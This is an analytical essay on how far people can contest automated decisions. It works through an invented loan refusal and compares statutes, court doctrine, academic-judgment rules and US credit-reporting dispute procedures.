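# Contesting an AI decision's inputs, data and authority instead of its judgment

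## What can be wrong with an automated decision?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer system makes wholly or largely by itself, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a benefit, renew a licence or invite someone to an interview. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as a benefit formula in a statute. Others use machine learning, which fits a statistical model to past cases and uses it to predict something about a new one. Both kinds of system make mistakes. The person affected is called the decision subject, and their ability to challenge the result is usually called contestability.

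People disagree about how far such a challenge should reach. An article in Pursuit (2021), a University of Melbourne magazine, listed three things people might be allowed to contest: the data, the programmed process even when the system has followed it, or the use of an algorithm in the first place. One proposal is to let people challenge whatever a reviewer can check, meaning the data, the rule, the system's authority and the procedure, but not the system's inference from the facts to a conclusion. The reviewer may be an official, a tribunal, a court or a company employee. The proposal combines ideas from statutes, the doctrines courts apply when reviewing officials, and recent scholarship on algorithms, and has no single author.

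### One loan, part by part

Marta, an invented applicant, asks a European lender for €12,000. She earns €4,000 a month before tax and pays €600 a month on a car loan and €400 on a student loan, so debts take 25% of her income. The lender's system estimates the probability that she will repay as 1 minus 0.6 times her debt-to-income ratio, and it approves anyone whose estimate exceeds 0.80. Marta should score 1 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.85 and get the loan, but she gets a refusal. Real scoring models use many more facts about a person, but they have the same parts.

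An automated decision can be wrong because the system had no authority to make it. According to the Australian Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025), a system that makes an administrative decision needs express legislative authority, and the legislation must name an office-holder with ultimate responsibility. A private lender needs no statute to turn Marta down, though the law may limit how it does so. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) describes one such limit, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with legal or similar effects. There are exceptions for consent and for decisions necessary to enter into a contract. If Marta's lender fits no exception, its refusal has an authority defect, even if every figure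 in her file is correct.

The data can also be wrong, as they were in Marta's case. The company that issued her car loan sold it to another firm, both firms reported it to the credit bureau, and the lender's file now shows two car loans at €600 a month each. Her recorded debts come to €1,600 a month, her ratio is 40%, and the formula gives 1 − 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.76. Without the duplicate, the same formula gives 0.85. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) lists redundant credit entries among its examples of input errors, along with an outdated employment status and a public record that belongs to someone of the same name. Applicants often cannot see these errors, because they typically know only the details they entered themselves. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide for Australian agencies,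 recommends that agencies using third-party data consider letting people dispute its accuracy.

The system then applies a rule or a model. Suppose the bureau's file is clean and the lender's written policy says to divide debts by income before tax, but a programmer used Marta's take-home pay of €2,900. Her ratio becomes 34.5%, the estimate falls to 0.793, and she misses the threshold by less than a percentage point. This is a rule error, which a reviewer can find by comparing the code with the policy, without judging how well the policy identifies people who repay. The Commonwealth Ombudsman points out that disclosing the rules doesn't show whether the code implements them correctly, and that the practical check is to run test cases with the staff responsible for the policy.

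The next step is the inference from "debts take 25% of her income" to "she will repay with probability 0.85". Anyone with the right documents can verify the ratio, but no document contains the probability, because it is a conclusion about the future. In government, the equivalent step often applies an evaluative standard. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel gives the examples of whether someone is a fit and proper person or has made reasonable efforts, and warns that automation becomes riskier as a decision calls for more human cognition. This step is the judgment, and it goes wrong when 0.85 is a poor estimate for people like Marta, even though the facts are true and the formula is the one the lender chose.

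A threshold turns the estimate into a yes or a no. If the lender's board approved 0.80 but someone typed 0.90 into the settings, Marta's 0.85 would fail, which is also a rule error. Comparing the settings with the board's minutes would reveal that error, but it would not settle a complaint that 0.80 is too strict. That complaint is about how many good borrowers a lender may turn away to avoid bad ones.

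The outcome alone can be wrong, as when the system approves Marta but a faulty export files her among the refusals. The last possible fault is in the notice. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, a proper statement of reasons typically sets out the decision, the findings on material facts and the ways to challenge it. If the law requires notice and the decision maker omits it, the decision has a procedural defect. The omission may have no bearing on whether Marta deserved the loan, but without notice she may never learn about the second car loan. Pursuit recounts how seven Houston teachers and their union successfully argued that a school performance-scoring system breached due process. The teachers' contracts had ended because of their scores, but they could not tell how the scores were calculated because the company behind the system treated its equations and decision rules as trade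 secrets.

### When the data are right and the estimate is wrong

In a variation of this case, Marta really does have two car loans at €600 each. Her ratio truly is 40%, the code matches the policy, and the formula again gives 0.76. But 84% of applicants with exactly these features would repay. The lender fitted its model to past borrowers, few of whom had two car loans, and the formula underestimates how likely such people are to repay. By the lender's own standard of 0.80, she should get the loan, but her file has no errors to correct, and a rerun would give 0.76 again.

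Freiesleben and colleagues offer definitions that keep these situations apart. They begin with the true outcome. Let y be 1 if person i would repay and 0 if she would not. The decision that matches the truth, which they call normatively correct, is

d∗(i) = y

Nobody can observe y on the day of the decision, so the lender relies on features x, such as income and debts. Let p(x) be the true probability that a person with features x repays, and let τ (tau) be the threshold. The decision that the true features warrant, which they call epistemically correct, is

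d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise

The lender does not have x or p either. It has recorded features x̃, which may contain errors, and an estimated model p̂. The actual decision is therefore

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise

A decision is epistemically contestable when d̂(x̃) differs from d(x), and normatively contestable when it differs from d∗(i). A decision is normatively correct if it accords with a principle the decision maker has adopted, here lending to people who will repay, whether or not that principle is just. The lender also chooses the threshold, based on how much risk of error it will accept.

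The actual decision can differ from the warranted one because x̃, p̂ or both are wrong. A warranted decision can still get the outcome wrong, since even a perfect estimate is only a probability. Suppose the true repayment probability for applicants with two car loans is 0.76. Refusing them is then warranted at a threshold of 0.80, yet 76 of every 100 would have repaid.

| Marta's situation | Estimate from recorded data, p̂(x̃) | Estimate from true data, p̂(x) | True probability, p(x) | Decision her true features warrant |
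|---|---|---|---|---|
| One car loan, recorded twice | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.85 | Approve |
| Two real car loans, poor estimate | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.84 | Approve |
| Two real car loans, good estimate, but she would repay | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Refuse |

The lender refuses her in every row. A challenge to the data replaces x̃ with x, which changes the refusal to an approval only in the top row. To contest a poor estimate, she would need evidence about p̂, for example that equally accurate models would approve her (predictive multiplicity). To contest a warranted refusal, she would need true and relevant facts that the system never considered (overruling evidence). Rule errors fit the notation less neatly, because the lender has run some function other than its chosen p̂. The remedy is to restore the chosen one, whether or not it predicts well. The notation doesn't cover authority or procedure, so a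 refusal can agree with both d(x) and d∗(i) and still be unlawful.

A short theorem in the same work shows why correcting the data is such a strong way to contest a decision. Assume that the model decides correctly whenever it has true features. If Marta proves that her features are x and not x̃, and the model gives different decisions for the two, then the actual decision was not the warranted one. The assumption is strong, as the middle row of the table shows, but the lender can't easily deny it without questioning the model it relies on. The theorem also applies only if the error changed the decision. If Marta's true debts had been €1,500 a month, the duplicate would have lowered her estimate from 0.775 to 0.685, and the lender would have refused her with or without it. To find out whether the error changed her decision, she needs the lender to rerun the model with corrected data or let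 her try other inputs on it.

### Contestation, recourse and merits review

Much of the technical research on helping refused applicants is about algorithmic recourse, which is advice on what they could change about themselves to get a better result next time, rather than about contesting the decision. In the case where Marta's single car loan appears twice, the advice would be to cut her monthly payments by about €270, because recorded payments just below €1,333 would lift the estimate over 0.80. This describes the model accurately but is terrible advice, since she would be paying down real debts to make up for one that does not exist.

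Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, call a decision contestable when the person affected receives information solid enough to support a demand for its revocation. They use "revocation" for several remedies, including review, correction, reconsideration and a rerun. Contestation concerns a past decision, whereas recourse concerns a future one. In recourse, the applicant accepts the refusal as sound and the lender tells her how to pass, so the two cooperate. An applicant who contests believes that something went wrong, and the lender may have reasons not to help her find it. Huang and Grote also distinguish both from justification, which asks whether anyone should use the model at all. Justification requires developers and authorities to show that the model is reliable across the population, whereas contestation requires the person refused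 to find the error.

The same sentence can serve recourse or contestation. "With a ratio below 33% you would have got the loan" is advice to someone whose ratio is 40%, but evidence of a mistake to Marta, who knows that hers is 25%. Huang and Grote discuss a mortgage applicant in a similar position, Aisha, whose bank may have made a clerical error, used the wrong formula for the ratio, or relied on outdated figures. They doubt that automatically generated explanations will reliably include the sentence she needs, and think it would be easier for the bank to confirm the record with her and rerun the application. That would catch the clerical error and the outdated figures, but it would catch the wrong formula only if the bank also showed her the ratio it had computed.

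Merits review is broader than either. The reviewer decides the case afresh and may replace the original judgment. A merits reviewer could confirm that Marta's two car loans are real, find no fault in the data or the code, and still lend to her because she has held the same job for fifteen years. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel expects laws that authorise automation to include a similarly broad power, which lets the responsible person substitute a new decision when the system's was not the "correct or preferable" one. The person using this power does not have to identify which part of the system failed.

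Huang and Grote distinguish two standards for how much a challenger must prove. Under a triggering standard, showing a serious possibility of error is enough to start a review. Under an overturn standard, the evidence must be strong enough to reverse the decision. They use the triggering standard in their own account. A letter from the original car-loan company confirming that it sold the debt should meet that standard. To overturn the refusal, Marta also needs the rerun, because only the new figure of 0.85 shows that the duplicate changed the outcome. If both car loans are real, she may struggle even to trigger a review, since she would have to know something about how the model treats people like her.

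### What the proposal admits and what it closes

Once a review begins, someone has to settle what the reviewer may examine. Lyons and colleagues thought it clear that a reviewer could check the input data, "but what else?" They had analysed 65 submissions on a draft Australian framework for AI ethics, some of which wanted people to be able to contest an algorithm's design, including its features, training data and decision rules, as well as its effects on whole groups. The proposal has a shorter list. It admits four grounds, each of which a reviewer can settle without redoing the judgment:

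- Input error: a recorded fact about the person is false, outdated or belongs to someone else.
- Rule error: the system applied a rule other than the intended one, or a programmer coded the right rule wrongly.
- Authority defect: the law or the system's own terms did not permit it to make this decision, or to make it in this way.
- Procedural defect: a required step, such as notice, a hearing or proper adoption of the rule, was missing.

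Under this kind of review, Marta may not raise any ground that would require the reviewer to judge whether she will repay. She may not argue that the formula gives debt too much weight, or that 0.76 is a poor estimate for people with two car loans. She may not argue that 0.80 is too high a bar, unless a statute or the lender's own policy sets a different one. She also can't rely on her fifteen years in one job if the system never asked about them, because that omission doesn't make any recorded fact false. If one of the four grounds succeeds, either the lender corrects the record or the code and reruns the system, or a body with the proper authority decides again by the proper procedure. Marta gets whatever result follows.

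Both philosophical accounts would allow more. Freiesleben and colleagues would let her bring both evidence against the estimate and new facts. Huang and Grote give the example of Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model places at high risk of chronic fatigue. The pattern behind the prediction is sound in general, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that he probably belongs to the other 5%, and Huang and Grote accept that argument as a basis for contesting the prediction. Under the proposal he has no grounds to contest it, because nothing on record about him is false and the model worked as its makers intended.

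## Why would review leave the judgment alone?

Some legislatures have already drawn a line close to the one that excludes Yaojun. Minnesota's consumer privacy act, in force for most organisations since 31 July 2025, covers profiling, the use of personal data to analyse or predict something about a person. Its section *Consumer Personal Data Rights* applies when a company uses profiling to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The person affected may question the result, learn the reason for it and review the data used. Where feasible, the company must also tell them what they could have done to get a different decision. If the decision was based on inaccurate data, the company must correct the data and re-evaluate the decision.

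The act provides no such remedy when the result is based on accurate data. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's consumer guide, *Minnesota Consumer Data Privacy Act*, uses "question" and "contest" interchangeably, but its example is an outdated credit report. Under a rule like this, Marta could get the duplicate car loan removed and her application reconsidered. If both loans were real and the estimate was poor, she could ask for the reason and be told that her debts take 40% of her income, but she couldn't get the application reconsidered. The act also lets companies withhold trade secrets and contains no express remedy for a coding mistake, so it offers less than the proposal does for rule errors.

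Colorado has gone further with SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The law's duties begin on 1 January 2027, and *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. People who receive an adverse decision can ask to see and correct the data behind it, but the duty to correct does not extend to opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). Someone in Marta's position could correct the second car loan but not the 0.76.

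The same people can also ask for "meaningful human review". As introduced, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) defined this as review by a trained person who can override the decision, considers relevant primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. That is close to merits review, but companies owe it only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The 2024 law that SB 26-189 replaced, which never took effect, would have required review wherever technically feasible. The law firm ZwillGen says in *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026) that the new wording may let companies limit appeals when they make too many decisions to review individually.

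The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) give examples of how this might work. In one, a system refuses a shopper who applies for a store credit card at the checkout. The reviewer may stop after finding that the system worked properly and that the shopper's credit score was below the cut-off. In another, a property company declines to renew a low-income tenant's lease because its system predicts that the tenant won't pay. The data are correct, and they show that the tenant has always paid in full and on time. The company would normally have to audit the system, and if it could not fix the problem, a reviewer would have to decide the case afresh from the tenant's own evidence.

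The shopper gets roughly what the proposal offers, and the tenant may get full merits review. The difference is mainly due to the stakes, because the draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable when a decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need. The department revised the draft on 6 October, and the attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January. The revised version still excludes scores and predictions from the correction right, an exclusion that Crenshaw (2026) welcomed in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

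### The competence argument

Legislators may settle on lines like these because they are cheap, or because businesses will accept them. There is also an argument of principle, which starts from what reviewers are good at. Courts and universities have long relied on versions of it. Set out in full, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reviewer should overturn a decision only on questions that it can answer more reliably than the decision maker did.
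2. A reviewer can answer questions about data, rules, authority and procedure more reliably.
3. A reviewer cannot do so for the inference, if the system is better at inference than the reviewer is.
4. Therefore the reviewer should look at the data, the rule, the authority and the procedure, and leave the inference alone.

A reviewer can correct the system's data without being cleverer than the system. A reviewer who has the car-loan company's letter, the board's minutes or the statute has better evidence than the system had, and that evidence usually needs little interpretation.

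Inference is different because the reviewer and the system may be working from the same evidence. Suppose the lender's system decides 90% of cases correctly, a reviewer reading the same files decides 80% correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 260 of every 1,000 cases. The system will be right in 180 of those (0.9 × 0.2 × 1,000) and the reviewer in 80 (0.1 × 0.8 × 1,000). If the reviewer's view always prevailed, there would be 100 more wrong decisions than without review.

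But people don't contest decisions at random. Applicants who know they manage money well, or that something odd happened in their case, are probably more likely to complain. Suppose the system is right in only 70% of the cases people contest, while the reviewer is still right in 80%. In 1,000 contested cases, the reviewer will now be right in 240 of their disagreements and the system in 140. So the system has to be better than the reviewer on contested cases, and its accuracy across all applicants doesn't establish that. The system may still be better on those cases, because many people who are refused will complain whatever the merits.

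The calculation also assumes that the reviewer has only the information the system had. But the reviewer may also know about Marta's fifteen years in one job, or Yaojun's thalassemia. A doctor who is worse than the hospital's model at predicting fatigue in general may still do better with Yaojun, because the doctor knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. A defender of the proposal can answer that weighing the new fact is itself a judgment, and that reviewers may give too much weight to whatever the applicant chooses to tell them. That risk is a reason to treat new facts with care, but it doesn't show that reviewers would do better by ignoring them.

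The argument supports deferring to the system's inferences, but a rule against reviewing them needs further justification. A reviewer who cannot usually improve on an inference may still be able to recognise a terrible one, just as someone who cannot forecast better than a meteorologist can tell that something has gone wrong with a forecast of snow in Cairo in July.

### Cost, consistency and gaming

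Defenders of a narrow review often have three other arguments, of which cost is the simplest. A fresh decision takes a trained person's time, while rerunning the system on a corrected record takes very little. This matters when a company refuses thousands of applications a week. However, checking data can be expensive too. A draft Colorado rule would give companies fifteen days to list every third party holding relevant data that the companies do not hold themselves. Crenshaw objected that companies cannot reasonably trace every upstream vendor that fast. Cost is a reason to ration every kind of review, and some judgments would be cheaper to reconsider than some records would be to trace.

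One argument for leaving the judgment alone is consistency. If reviewers can replace the system's estimate with their own, two applicants with identical files may get different answers because only one complained or because one drew a lenient reviewer. After a correction and a rerun, Marta is treated like every other applicant whose debts take 25% of their income. But the formula that underrates people with two car loans underrates all of them, and a rule against questioning it stops reviewers from fixing the error.

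The gaming argument is that people will learn which stories persuade reviewers, whether or not the stories are true. Facts with documents behind them are harder to fake. But this advantage depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Colorado's August draft, the consumer's word is enough to establish that data are wrong if the company got them from someone other than the consumer and has no documents to support them.

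Businesses also worry about a different kind of gaming, in which people use disclosed scores to work out how a model operates. Crenshaw asked Colorado to let companies disclose the categories of data behind a score instead of the score itself. Doing so would weaken the proposal as well as fuller forms of review. If the lender told Marta only that it had considered "income and debts", she would have no reason to suspect that a programmer had used her take-home pay.

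### Bazelon and Leventhal on technical decisions

American judges argued over much the same question in the 1970s. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages, under a statute that let it regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, and other companies challenged the order. The science was uncertain, because people also absorbed lead from food, water and paint, and nobody could say exactly how much harm came from car exhausts. A three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the order down two to one, but the full court reheard the case and upheld the order five to four in *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976).

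Judge Skelly Wright's majority opinion held that the agency could act on a significant risk without proof of actual harm. Wright examined the scientific evidence at length to see whether the agency's conclusion was rational, not to reach his own conclusion about lead.

Chief Judge David Bazelon voted with the majority but thought that judges should not review scientific evidence at all, because review by "technically illiterate judges" was "dangerously unreliable". Judges who disagreed about policy would each find a plausible reading of the studies to support them. The panel and the full court, for example, had read the same studies and come to opposite conclusions. Bazelon wanted courts to concentrate on the agency's procedures and insist that they expose its reasoning to scientists and the public.

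Judge Harold Leventhal wrote separately to disagree with Bazelon. He argued that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them, including whether their decisions were rational. Judges could learn the necessary science as background, as they already did in patent cases. Leventhal thought it would be better to have no judicial review than a "charade" in which courts appeared to approve decisions they had not understood. He favored modest substantive review, in which courts would show restraint without abdicating their role. They would examine the agency's record and reasoning and send the decision back if there was a gap.

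Bazelon's position resembles the proposal, except that he still wanted someone competent to scrutinise the judgment. He accepted that judges were poor at assessing science, and wanted procedure to put the science in front of people who were good at it. When a lender refuses Marta, no scientific community reads the file, and the lender may treat the model as a trade secret. A procedural check that only confirms the lender sent the right notice gives her much less than Bazelon wanted to give the public. Leventhal's answer applies when a reviewer goes from deferring to the judgment to not examining it. A reviewer who could not produce a better estimate than 0.76 could still ask what supports it, and send the case back if the lender had no answer.

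Bazelon applied the procedural approach later in 1976, when the same court reviewed a rule about the environmental effects of nuclear fuel, which regulators used when licensing power plants. His opinion held that the proceedings had not properly explored the disposal of nuclear waste, and suggested ways to explore it, such as cross-examination, discovery of documents and technical advisory committees. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1978). It held that Congress had set the procedures for making rules of this kind, and that agencies could add to them but courts generally could not require them to.

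This meant judges could enforce procedures but could invent them only in very rare circumstances. If the same thinking applies to automated decisions, a challenge to procedure can only be as strong as the procedures that a legislature or the decision maker has already adopted. If a lender promises applicants only a letter of refusal, for example, they would have few procedural grounds for a challenge.

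American courts continued to review the substance of agency decisions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science, as opposed to simple findings of fact. But that same month, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), it rejected an agency's decision to drop a rule requiring airbags or automatic seatbelts, because the agency had not explained why it didn't simply require airbags. Courts therefore treat predictions and facts differently, as the proposal does, but they still expect agencies to give reasons for their predictions, as Leventhal wanted.

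### The English rule on academic judgment

The rule for English universities is closer to the proposal. Under the Higher Education Act 2004, students in England and Wales can take unresolved complaints to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator for Higher Education (OIA), except to the extent that they concern academic judgment. In *Clark v University of Lincolnshire and Humberside* (2000), the Court of Appeal similarly accepted that students could sue a university for breach of contract, but held that some questions, such as what mark a student deserves, were unsuitable for judges, whose opinions on them would be "jejune and inappropriate".

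Suppose a student gets 58 for a dissertation and needs 60. She can complain to the OIA that someone added up the marks wrongly, that the university skipped the second marking its own rules required, or that the board ignored medical evidence she had sent in, but not that the dissertation deserved 62. If she wins, the usual remedy is for the university to reconsider the matter properly. The OIA does not mark the dissertation, just as a reviewer under the proposal would not re-estimate Marta's chance of repaying.

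The OIA interprets the exception fairly narrowly. A decision counts as an academic judgment only if expert academic opinion is essential to it, so being made by an academic isn't enough. The exception covers whether a dissertation shows original thought, but not whether the examiner was biased, followed the rules or got the facts right. The OIA will consider allegations of bias even though they are about how the examiner reached the judgment.

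England's exam regulator, Ofqual, applied a similar limit to a statistical model in 2020. The pandemic had cancelled school-leaving exams, so the model adjusted teachers' predicted grades, partly using each school's past results. Under Ofqual's original appeal rules, a school could complain that an exam board had used the wrong data or misapplied the procedure, but not that the model had misjudged a particular pupil. Almost 40% of A-level grades in England came out lower than teachers had predicted, and after a few days of protest the government abandoned the model's grades. This was one episode in unusual circumstances, but unlike students with marked dissertations, these pupils could complain that nobody had read their work.

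### What makes deference tolerable

No outsider will review the judgment behind the student's 58, but other experts have usually been involved already. Universities commonly have a second marker look at important work. An external examiner from another university checks that standards are comparable, and a board approves the final results. These experts can recognise careless marking. Most students also receive many marks from different people, so one harsh examiner rarely determines their overall result.

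The lender could give its AI system something like peers by sending Marta's file to several independently built models and checking whether they agreed. This is technically easy, but neither the Minnesota nor the Colorado statute requires it, and a lender that keeps its model secret also prevents outsiders from examining it. If several lenders buy the same model, it may assess each of Marta's applications, and she can lose the other protection that students have, which is being judged by different examiners.

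A good system's best claim to deference is its track record. Few examiners could say how often their marks proved right, or even agree on what that would mean, but a lender can compare its system's estimates with whether borrowers repaid. If the system predicted that 85% of a group would repay and 85% did, that is better evidence of competence than most human experts can offer. However, lenders see repayments only from the people they lend to. If the system refuses everyone scored below 0.80, the lender never finds out whether applicants scored at 0.76 would have repaid, so it has the least evidence about the people who want to contest.

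Examiners also have professional duties. A university can discipline an examiner who marks a dissertation without reading it, and most examiners would be ashamed to do so. A model has no duties, so any equivalent has to fall on the companies that build and use it. Colorado's 2024 law would have required companies to take reasonable care, carry out impact assessments and run risk-management programmes. According to *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, by the law firm Goodwin, the 2026 law replaced all three with notices and individual rights modelled on credit-reporting law. Goodwin expects some companies to keep testing their systems anyway, for fear of discrimination claims. Even so, it is strange to put scores beyond correction while removing the duties that might have given people a reason to trust them.

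The owner of an AI system can therefore earn deference to its judgment by publishing results, paying for independent checks and accepting legal responsibility. Being more accurate than the reviewer is only part of earning that deference, although under the competence argument it would be enough.

### Objections from outside the competence argument

Some critics would object even if the system's judgment were excellent. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) argues that performance and legitimacy are separate. People want to know whether someone has the right to decide about them, for reasons they can follow and with a real chance of a second look, and accuracy does not settle that. If Abiri is right, the first premise of the competence argument is false, because review has purposes other than getting more decisions right.

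Defenders of the proposal can accept much of this. Abiri does not ask for an explanation of every output, and suggests substitutes, including published principles for the system, short letters giving reasons and predictable ways to contest a result. A lender could provide all of these without letting anyone replace its estimates. The protests over the 2020 exam grades suggest that applicants might not find this arrangement credible, but that is an empirical question.

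Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for a fuller right in *The Right to Contest AI*. They note that American proposals have mostly tried to regulate whole systems, for example through audits, and argue that individuals should also be able to contest decisions about themselves, under a right modelled on due process. Due process has traditionally served both to catch mistakes and to treat people as entitled to respond when someone in power makes a decision about them. A right to correct the record partly serves the first purpose, but it does little for someone who thinks a lender understood her finances perfectly and still drew the wrong conclusion.

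Kaminski and Urban also distinguish schemes for contesting decisions by whether they set precise rules or open standards, and by whether they provide only a procedure or substantive rights as well. A fuller right would need more than a procedure. If Marta could argue before a human reviewer that 0.76 was too low, but the reviewer had no standard for when an estimate was unacceptable, she would get a hearing and perhaps nothing else. One of their case studies, the US Fair Credit Billing Act, works partly because it deals with well-defined and largely checkable billing errors, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. The reply to Kaminski and Urban is therefore that wider rights are valuable when someone can say what counts as winning, which is still hard to do for predictions.

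In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh begins with what people need for informed self-advocacy, her term for looking after their own interests. This includes planning around the rules that institutions apply to them and holding decision makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. Both require explanations of what the rules are, why the institution has them and how they produced a particular result. Someone who can see only her data can't do much of either. Marta might confirm that every figure is correct and still not know why having two car loans counts so heavily against her.

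Vredenburgh argues for explanations, but it doesn't follow that a reviewer must be able to overturn the judgment. A law could give Marta a full explanation of the estimate and still limit her challenge to the four checkable grounds. Similarly, people in Minnesota can learn the reason for a decision whether or not the data were wrong. But this arrangement helps people plan much more than it helps them hold decision-makers accountable. If Marta learned that the formula was based on a handful of borrowers from ten years ago, she would know what was wrong with it but have no way to contest it.

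In *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics* (2020), Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest four aspects of AI medical diagnosis: how the system uses their data, whether it is biased, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and health professionals. The proposal's list already includes data, and the division of work partly overlaps with authority and procedure, for instance when the rules require a doctor to confirm a diagnosis and none did. The list does not include bias or performance.

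A defender might say that bias and performance belong to regulators, because they are facts about a system rather than any one patient. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, a law review article, calls instead for a group right to contest AI systems. Either approach could work better than thousands of patients separately requesting the same statistics. But neither helps the competence argument much. A reviewer can find out whether a diagnostic system misses more cancers in women than in men by comparing past diagnoses with later biopsies, without diagnosing anybody. Reviewers can therefore check bias and performance in the sense that matters to the argument, and the proposal leaves them out for some other reason.

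## How well does correction work in credit reporting?

The competence argument assumes that reviewers can reliably settle questions about data. The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, passed in 1970, is the longest-running test of that assumption. It lets people correct the records that lenders, insurers, landlords and employers use to judge them, but mostly does not regulate the judgments themselves.

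Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, keep files on most American adults. These credit bureaus collect information from lenders, debt collectors and other firms, which the act calls furnishers, and sell it as credit reports. A formula turns each report into a score, and a lender decides how to use the score. One company may therefore have supplied an applicant's data, another stored it, a third designed the formula and a fourth made the decision.

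### From refusal to new score

Suppose a US lender turns Marta down because her credit report lists her car loan twice. The lender must send her an adverse-action notice naming the bureau that supplied the report and explaining that she has 60 days to ask for a free copy and can dispute anything inaccurate in it. If the lender used a credit score, it must also include the score and the main factors that lowered it. One factor might be that she owes too much on her accounts. That matches her file, but she couldn't tell from it that one of the accounts is a duplicate.

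Next she asks the bureau for her file. The bureau has to show her almost everything in it, including where the entries came from, so she can see that two companies are reporting what looks like the same loan.

Marta can now file a dispute for free. In *How do I dispute an error on my credit report?*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that supervises the credit bureaus, advises people to contact both the credit bureau and the company that provided the information, known as the furnisher. Contacting only the furnisher would be a mistake, because Marta can generally sue it for a careless investigation only if the dispute reached it through a credit bureau.

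The bureau has five business days to forward the dispute to the furnisher, along with the relevant information Marta sent. The two companies usually communicate through an automated system that reduces the dispute to a short code, sometimes with a line of text or an attached document. The furnisher investigates and reports back, normally in time for the bureau to finish within 30 days.

The bureau must correct or delete the entry if it is inaccurate, incomplete or unverifiable. On paper this helps Marta, because she doesn't have to prove that the second loan is a duplicate. If she loses, she can add a short statement to her file giving her side, but the usual scoring formulas ignore it.

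Once the bureau deletes the duplicate, any new score will reflect Marta's real debts. But the act gives her only a corrected file and not, as Minnesota's privacy act would, a new decision, so the old refusal stands. She has to apply again. If she wanted the money for a house, someone else may have bought it by then.

### What a dispute cannot reach

Marta can dispute information in her file, but not the scoring formula or the lender's cut-off. The act doesn't require a bureau to include scores or other "predictors" when it discloses a file, although a separate provision lets people obtain a credit score and the main factors behind it. Other laws, most importantly those against discrimination, limit how lenders use scores. Even for facts in the file, several appeals courts allow a lawsuit only if the alleged error is "objectively and readily verifiable".

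Missing facts are harder to fix than false ones. The news organisation ProPublica (2026) describes Kwami Abdul-Bey, an Air Force veteran who said that ten years of mortgage payments had wrongly disappeared from his credit history and that the bureaus refused to restore them. Several lenders then told him that his credit history was too short. The act lets people dispute incomplete information, but it doesn't generally require lenders to report to the bureaus. People with thin credit files, who have borrowed little, are in a similar position even when the bureaus have made no mistake.

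Individual disputes are also badly suited to fixing rule errors. According to Goodwin, New York alleged that a coding change at Equifax in March and April 2022 lowered the scores of more than 75,000 people in the state. The CFPB found that Equifax had put test code on a live server that ran a scoring model. Because the mistake was in the scoring software, someone who ordered her file at the time could have found every entry correct and had nothing to dispute.

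Equifax paid New York $725,000 in a January 2025 settlement over a credit score error. Law360's *Equifax Agrees To $100M Deal To End Credit Score Error Suit* reports that in August 2026 the company agreed to pay $100 million to settle a class action over the same error. Regulators and class-action lawyers could check for the error by comparing many people's scores and demanding to see the code, but almost nobody affected could check for it themselves.

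### How often reports are wrong

In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, carried out the most careful study of errors in credit reports. It recruited a nationally representative sample of 1,001 people with credit histories. A researcher helped each person check their reports from the three bureaus for errors that might matter to a lender. Participants used the ordinary process to dispute any errors they found, and the FTC then compared their new reports and scores with the old ones.

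Of the 1,001 participants, 262 reported at least one potentially material error, and 206 of them had at least one report changed as a result. The changes altered 129 people's credit scores. About 5% of all participants moved into a better risk tier, one of the bands lenders use to decide whom to lend to and at what interest rate. Roughly 200 million Americans had credit files at the time, so if the sample was representative, correcting errors would have moved about 10 million people into a better tier.

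Nearly four in five of the people who reported an error got something changed, which is encouraging for correction rights. But they had a researcher helping them, and most people who apply for a car loan do not. A change also doesn't prove that the entry was false, because bureaus must delete entries that nobody can verify, even true ones. Some of the 56 people who got no change may have been right about the error. The study probably missed most errors that made people look more creditworthy than they were, because few people would dispute those.

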